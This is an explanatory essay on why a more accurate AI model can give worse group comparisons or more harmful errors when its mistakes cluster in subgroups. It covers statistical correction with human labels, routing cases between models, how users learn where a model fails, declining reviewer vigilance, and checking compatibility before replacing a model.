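A more accurate labeller gives a worse estimate of the difference between two groups when its average error differs more between them than a weaker labeller's does. Accuracy alone can't reveal this because it counts all errors the same, whichever group they are in and whether they turn a no into a yes or a yes into a no.

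### When the model's label defines the groups

Sometimes researchers use a model's labels to sort cases into groups and get the outcome from another source. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) used language models and older tools to infer the race of 19,998 voters in North Carolina from their names and, in some cases, their addresses. The voters had reported their own race, so the researchers could calculate the true gaps between white and Black voters in party registration and age.

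Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest of any tool, but it labelled only about half of the voters in the sample. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats. Every tool's labels made this gap look smaller, because each inferred racial group included people of other races. Haiku's labels understated the gap the least, by 36%, while the worst tool's labels understated it by 65%.

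The best available labels for one research question can be the worst for another. Haiku's labels were the worst for estimating the age gap between White and Black voters. White voters were 4.3 years older on average, but using Haiku's labels gave a gap of about 10.3 years. Most of the excess arose because Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, which left the Black voters it did label unusually young. Pyethnicity, an older tool that labelled everyone with 78.5% accuracy, was off by only half a year.

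Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a similar problem in a study of pay. A small language model marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts offered remote work. It wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so anyone who checked only the marked adverts would have been reassured. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it marked correctly. Better-paid jobs tended to have long adverts that mentioned remote work only once.

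With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs on site. After correction, the figure was about 15%. When Farahat kept the number of missed jobs the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the shortfall disappeared, which suggests that most of it came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

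A researcher can remove these distortions without having people read every text. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for one method, prediction-powered inference. The method works as follows for a comparison of two groups.

1. The model labels every text, and the researcher calculates its share of yeses in each group.
2. People label a random sample from each group without seeing the model's labels.
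3. Within each sample, the researcher subtracts the model's share of yeses from the human share.
4. The researcher adds the result to the model's share for the whole group, then compares the two corrected shares.

Suppose people label 500 texts from each group in the earlier example. The model that errs only in group 1 labels 34% of that group's texts "yes". In the group 1 sample, the share people label "yes" will be about 4 points lower than the model's, so the corrected share is about 30%. The model makes no errors in group 2, so the share there stays at 30% and the false difference between the groups disappears.

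The correction is only an estimate, because another sample would contain slightly more or fewer of the model's errors. The following 95% margins of error for the difference between the groups assume that the researcher wants to describe only the 10,000 texts.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | ± 5.4 points |
| Labeller with 10% random errors, corrected | ± 3.7 points |
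| Labeller with 2% errors in one group, corrected | ± 1.6 points |

The more accurate labeller now gives the better estimate, even though all its errors are in one group. The correction removes the average error, whatever its pattern, and leaves only sampling noise, which is smaller when the model's labels match the human readers' labels more often.

If the model's labels often disagree with the human labels, using them makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. In this example, that happens when the two disagree on more than roughly 21% of texts. Researchers can avoid this loss of precision by multiplying the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 throughout the calculation. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate correct on average, and a suitable one makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

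Baumann and colleagues tested related methods. When researchers used model labels without correction, even mixed with some human labels, they found differences for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. With 100 human labels and a method called confidence-driven inference, the rate fell to the conventional 5%. This method has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, and adjusts for that uneven selection. Using the 100 human labels alone gave a rate of about 10%. But correction also raised the rate of missed real differences, by as much as 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

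Timoneda and Vallejo Vera saw the same trade-off in the tweets. Correction brought every model's estimate to within about 2 points of the human one, even for a model that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. But when people had labelled only 10% of the tweets, the 95% confidence interval was 25 points wide with the human labels alone, 30 with the best generative setup and 46 with the worst. Combining three open models before correcting narrowed the interval only to about 25 points, so the generative models' labels added little or nothing.

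Researchers are developing more precise methods. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can affect the precision of corrected estimates. In *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains the predictor to make the corrected estimate precise. In repeated samples from a real study of unconditional income, the method's 95% intervals contained the full study's result 94.7% of the time.

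All these methods require researchers to know each text's chance of being in the human sample. The correction fails if they pick the texts that are easiest to read or most recent. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends sampling separately from each subgroup that the study will compare. People should also read texts that the model labelled "no", or they will not find cases like the missed remote jobs.

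*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. But the margin of error depends mainly on how many texts the experts label, rather than their share of the collection. Five per cent of a million texts is far more than most studies need, while 5% of the roughly 2,900 tweets would be about 145, enough to detect only a large difference between the parties.

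## When to trust the stronger model

A researcher can pay people to relabel a random sample and correct for a model's mistakes. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax form usually has only the model's reputation to go on, and might reason like this:

1. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes than the weaker one.
2. It is therefore less likely to be wrong about my question.
3. I can therefore rely on its answer, or at least check it less.

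The more capable model normally has the lower overall error rate, but this depends on what people ask. Model A errs on 10% of cases in both the large group and the small one, while Model B errs on 1% of the large group and 21% of the small one. B has the lower overall error rate only while the small group makes up less than 45% of cases. If the small group is a set of rare diseases, B is better for a family doctor, but A is better for a clinic that treats almost only those diseases.

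*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why users may see more errors than they expect. It treats a model's knowledge as points scattered along a line, with less reliable answers in the gaps between them. If one gap is 1 unit long and another is 9, the average gap is 5. But a random question falls in the long gap nine times out of ten, so the gap a question falls in averages 8.2 units. Adding points improves the average answer but still leaves some long gaps. Users who rely on a benchmark with questions like their own shouldn't be misled, since those questions also fall mostly in the long gaps.

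The second step is sound for someone who doesn't know which group their question belongs to, because their best estimate of the chance of an error is 2% with B and 10% with A. It fails for someone who knows that the question belongs to the small group, where B is wrong twice as often as A. But concentrated errors don't always make this step fail. The customer-service assistant that made 40% of its errors on foreign-currency refunds was still better than its predecessor at every type of question, including refunds.

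The third step is the weakest because it goes from a comparison to an absolute judgement. That assistant got 8% of refund questions wrong, which is better than 14% but perhaps still too many to leave unchecked. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyses this choice with a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. A worker who overestimates the AI's chance of success delegates too much, and the quality of the work suffers in more situations, while one who underestimates it does too much by hand.

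### Why a known pattern can be an advantage

Concentrated errors are easier to guard against than scattered ones if people know where the errors are. Suppose a third model, C, has the same 2% error rate as B but errs equally often in both groups. In 10,000 cases, 500 of them from the small group, B and C each make 200 errors. An expert has time to check 500 answers and corrects every mistake in them. By checking the small group, the expert removes 105 of B's errors and leaves 95. Any 500 of C's answers contain about 10 errors, so about 190 remain, twice as many as with B.

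If no expert is available, whoever deploys the models can send the small group's cases to Model A and the rest to Model B.

| Arrangement | Errors, large group | Errors, small group | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everything | 950 | 50 | 10% |
| B for everything | 95 | 105 | 2% |
| B for the large group, A for the small one | 95 | 50 | 1.45% |
| B for everything, with an expert checking the small group | 95 | 0 | 0.95% |

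Splitting the cases between the models gives a lower overall error rate than using either model alone, and neither group's error rate exceeds 10%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* reaches the same conclusion in general terms. Users who can tell how reliable a model is on a given task gain from its uneven performance because they can delegate selectively.

If the deployer has to use one model for everything, the choice depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose an error in the large group does 1 unit of harm and an error in the small group does *k* units. Model A then does 950 + 50*k* units of harm and Model B does 95 + 105*k*. B does less harm until *k* reaches 855 ÷ 55, or about 15.5. That threshold is high, but some real cases would pass it. If the large group consists of questions about appointment times and the small one of questions about drug doses, a wrong dose could easily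 be worse than sixteen wrong appointments. The calculation also adds everyone's harm together. When the small group consists of people, B doubles their error rate while others benefit, and a lower total doesn't make that fair.

Splitting the cases works only if someone, or some program, can recognise which group a case belongs to. Suppose it correctly sends a share *s* of the small group's cases to Model A, but also sends a share *f* of the large group's cases there by mistake. The number of errors is then

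errors = 200 − 55*s* + 855*f*

This improves on B alone only if *s* is more than about 15.5 times *f*. A sorter that catches 90% of the small group and misdirects 2% of the large one lowers the error rate to 1.7%. One that catches 80% and misdirects 10% raises it to 2.4%. Because the large group has 19 times as many cases, even a modest rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit.

Many risky cases are not as easy to recognise as a foreign-currency refund, because a strong model that fails one easy question about a picture often answers three near-identical ones correctly. Perhaps the model could flag these cases itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they would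 solve. But a sorter that beats chance can still be useless here. If it caught 60% of the small group and misdirected 40% of the large one, the error rate would rise to 5.1%.

### Whether people can learn where a model fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) studied how people learn a system's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In its online game, objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned the player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The player could instead have a computer work out the right label, which earned nothing. The labels were random, so players could learn when Marvin failed but not how to judge the objects themselves.

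For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out the full rule only after about 45 rounds. Players generally earned more when one combination of two features described all of Marvin's failures than when it took two. They earned less when the objects had more features to track.

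Exceptions to the rule made learning harder. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the risky objects and never on the others, players' decisions still improved over time. When Marvin failed on 85% of the risky objects and 15% of the others, only about half of the players made the best choice, and that share hardly rose. This is discouraging, because real models also make some mistakes outside their weak spots. But the payments may explain part of the result. With a 15% failure rate, accepting Marvin's advice on an ordinary object earned only 1 cent on average, so players lost little by ignoring it.

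Users learn even less from experience when errors are rare. In 100 typical questions, a user of Model B would see about one error from the small group and one from the large group, too few to reveal a pattern. Marvin's players also found out after every round whether they had chosen well. *Learning to Trust* (2026) likewise found that people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading statements of confidence when they get immediate feedback, but notes that learning would probably be harder if feedback were delayed or absent.

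In the most recent of these experiments, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

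If the tool had worked as often for participants as it did in the demonstration, each chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. The value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6 cents, so people noticed the errors but adjusted too little. Participants who saw few errors bid far less than the tool was worth, perhaps because they doubted their own instructions to it.

Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may not mind a tool that fails in unhuman ways if they can see where it fails. People trust calculators with sums, for example, even though they don't expect them to write letters. The experiment didn't test this idea, because it didn't vary how easy the pattern was to see.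 According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

A developer who knows the pattern can tell users about it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular subgroups. A user would learn more from one sentence about Model B and the small group than from experience with several hundred questions.

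### What people infer from a right answer

Without such a description, people generalise from the answers they happen to see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then revised the estimate.

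People's generalisations were often reasonable but wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a footballer's position after several players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but the model failed. Vafa and colleagues also show that a better model can produce worse results when people generalise wrongly. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and the second all their mathematics, including the basic calculus that it gets wrong.

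The researchers then trained a small language model to predict people's beliefs, and used it to score how well those beliefs matched eight models' actual performance. When trusting a wrong answer and distrusting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse than weaker ones when mistakes have serious consequences.

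The scores don't support so strong a conclusion. They are very close together, and they leave out the stronger model's main advantage, which is that it gives fewer wrong answers. The researchers divided each total by its highest possible value, which depends on how many questions the model got wrong. With a weight of 99, the result is close to the average doubt people would have about the model's wrong answers, and it hardly reflects how many there were.

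On this reading, people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61% on the questions it got wrong. If a stronger model misses 20 questions in 100 and a weaker one misses 60, people with those levels of trust would wrongly accept about 12 answers from the stronger model and 37 from the weaker one. The stronger model would still do much less harm. But people in the study were no better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than those of far weaker models, so a lower error rate is not good evidence that people can tell when to trust a model.

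People also tend to assume that the same tasks are hard for an AI as for them. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), participants treated failure on a task that people find easy, or success on one they find hard, as strong evidence about the AI's overall ability. This can make people reject a good system over one silly mistake, or trust a system with simple work because it has solved something difficult.

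### Whether easy questions are safe

The second of those errors would do little harm if strong models never failed on easy questions. Researchers use the term "difficulty concordance" for the match between what people find hard and what a model gets wrong. If that match were perfect, people could rely on a model for easy questions and check only its answers to hard ones.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a safe zone in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, using additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical text-editing tasks. It measured an item's difficulty by how likely people thought the average person was to fail it. Nearly all the models made more mistakes on harder items, so human intuition was a useful guide, but even the easiest items weren't free of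 errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. In most other areas, they accepted too many wrong answers for the researchers to consider any level of difficulty safe. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer much less often than the raw models and gave more wrong answers instead. "Less reliable" in the title refers to these problems, even though the larger models gave more right answers.

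All 32 models are long out of date, and none reasoned at length before answering. In an online supplement, Zhou and colleagues list dozens of similar failures by somewhat later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

More recent results suggest that models are becoming reliable on easy questions in some areas. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost never wrong on easy questions in mathematics and symbol manipulation, though it did less well on pictures. It is probably even more reliable on ordinary easy questions, because the test was built from questions that some model had answered incorrectly.

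*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured whether models obey an instruction consistently across close variants of it. For instructions about word count, GPT-5's success rate fell from 96% on the usual measure to 88% on the stricter measure of consistency, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1% to 40%. The stronger model, GPT-5, was much more dependable, but its failure rate still tripled when the details of the instruction varied.

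*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested whether models are easier to mislead on problems that look easy. It gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed for the answer. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Each model had also rated the difficulty of the original problems in separate requests. The last column below shows the drop as a share of the model's original accuracy.

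| Model's own rating of the problem | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Drop | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 points | 26% |
| Fairly easy | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 points | 21% |
| Fairly hard | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 points | 17% |
| Hardest | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 points | 16% |

The red herring hurt performance most on problems the models rated as easy, but the difference between 17.6 points and 6.1 overstates the contrast. A model that never solves a problem can't do worse with a distraction added. In the hardest category, models had failed every clean attempt in 42% of cases, compared with 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu left these cases out, the trend shrank by about a quarter and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

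It is also unclear how irrelevant the passages are. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to stop developers from training on them, and shares them only with researchers who ask. The passages may have the same flaw as many of the supposedly irrelevant statements in the repeat of Apple's school mathematics test.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points of accuracy and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But the reasoning models started with higher accuracy, so they lost 17% of their right answers, while the others lost 31%. Both comparisons are uncertain because only five of the 38 models had no reasoning mode.

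Akimitsu adds that people are least likely to check the problems a model considers routine. This is plausible, but the experiment included no human reviewers. The experiment does give a clear reason not to use a model's own difficulty ratings to decide which answers to check. The models could identify the hardest problems, but they were about equally accurate on the problems they rated easiest and those they rated fairly easy.

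### Checking less as errors become rarer

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human attention which found that people watching for a rare signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Studies of automation have also found that reliable systems can make their operators complacent, and that operators who no longer do the work lose the experience they need to step in when something fails. A better model could therefore make its users worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

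Suppose Model A makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 200 get through. Model B makes only 200 mistakes, but if reviewers trusted it so much that they stopped checking, all 200 would get through and switching would not improve overall accuracy. In the small group, the number getting through would rise from 10 to 105. If reviewers still caught half of B's mistakes, the total getting through would fall to about 100, but the small group would still have about five times as many as under A.

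*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which regular users of AI described this loss of attention. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Another began checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Many deliberately checked less because the task was unimportant or they were short of time, and this saved them effort.

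The same researchers then had 36 people oversee a coding agent on Python tasks. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a test, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence that something was wrong. The experiment shows that people's confidence is a poor measure of how well they are checking. It can't show how far vigilance falls after an upgrade, because it compared kinds of failure, not weaker and stronger agents.

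*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at its finished work, and should supervise it while it works. But in the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who had a full log of an agent's steps still missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate.

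### What to check before replacing an older model

When a new model replaces an old one, some of what users learned about the old one also stops being true. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and the doctor, who doesn't know this, keeps trusting its predictions for them.

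In one experiment, people played a game with help from an AI called Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after 75 of 150 rounds. Players earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of mistake. When the updated Marvin failed on objects that players had learned to trust it with, they earned less than players whose Marvin never improved. They did worse while they learned the new pattern of mistakes, and then their results stabilized. A more accurate model might therefore be worth the disruption for people who will use it for years.

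A deployer can estimate the disruption in advance by running both models on the same cases:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the new model makes no new mistakes. In one test, Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better at ranking patients by risk, but its compatibility with the first was only 0.40. They also found that developers can penalise new mistakes during training, and up to a point this reduces accuracy only slightly.

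A strong new model will have a high overall compatibility score almost regardless of where its errors fall. If the old model is right on 90% of cases and the new one is wrong on 2%, compatibility can't be lower than about 98%. The deployer should therefore calculate compatibility separately for each subgroup. If Models A and B err independently within each group, their compatibility is 98% overall but only 79% in the small group. The calculation requires each model's answer to every case, which the deployer will already have after comparing the two models' error rates by subgroup.

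The deployer can also look for a level of difficulty at which the new model can work unsupervised. Vendrow and colleagues suggest testing a model on cleaned sets of questions of increasing difficulty, from single sums to high-school mathematics, and finding the hardest set on which it makes no mistakes. Even a perfect score on 150 questions is consistent with a true error rate of about 2%, so ruling out rarer mistakes requires a longer test. Passing a hard set doesn't guarantee that the model will pass an easier one, so each level needs its own test.

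The amount of checking a model needs can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called READY, which compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. A deployer can run a similar trial with the staff who will do the reviewing. Adding some answers with known mistakes, including the kinds the new model tends to make, shows how many the staff catch. Repeating the trial after a few months shows whether they have begun to check less. If they miss too many mistakes, a second model can serve as an extra check, but it may share the first one's mistakes.

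If the new model is worse on some subgroup, the deployer can keep using the old one for those cases, provided that staff or software can identify them with few false alarms. Otherwise, people should review that subgroup, or the deployer should weigh the extra errors there against the gains elsewhere, as in the calculation with the 15.5 threshold. Either way, users need to know which kinds of answer have become less reliable. The doctor could have avoided the new mistakes if given a single warning about elderly patients.
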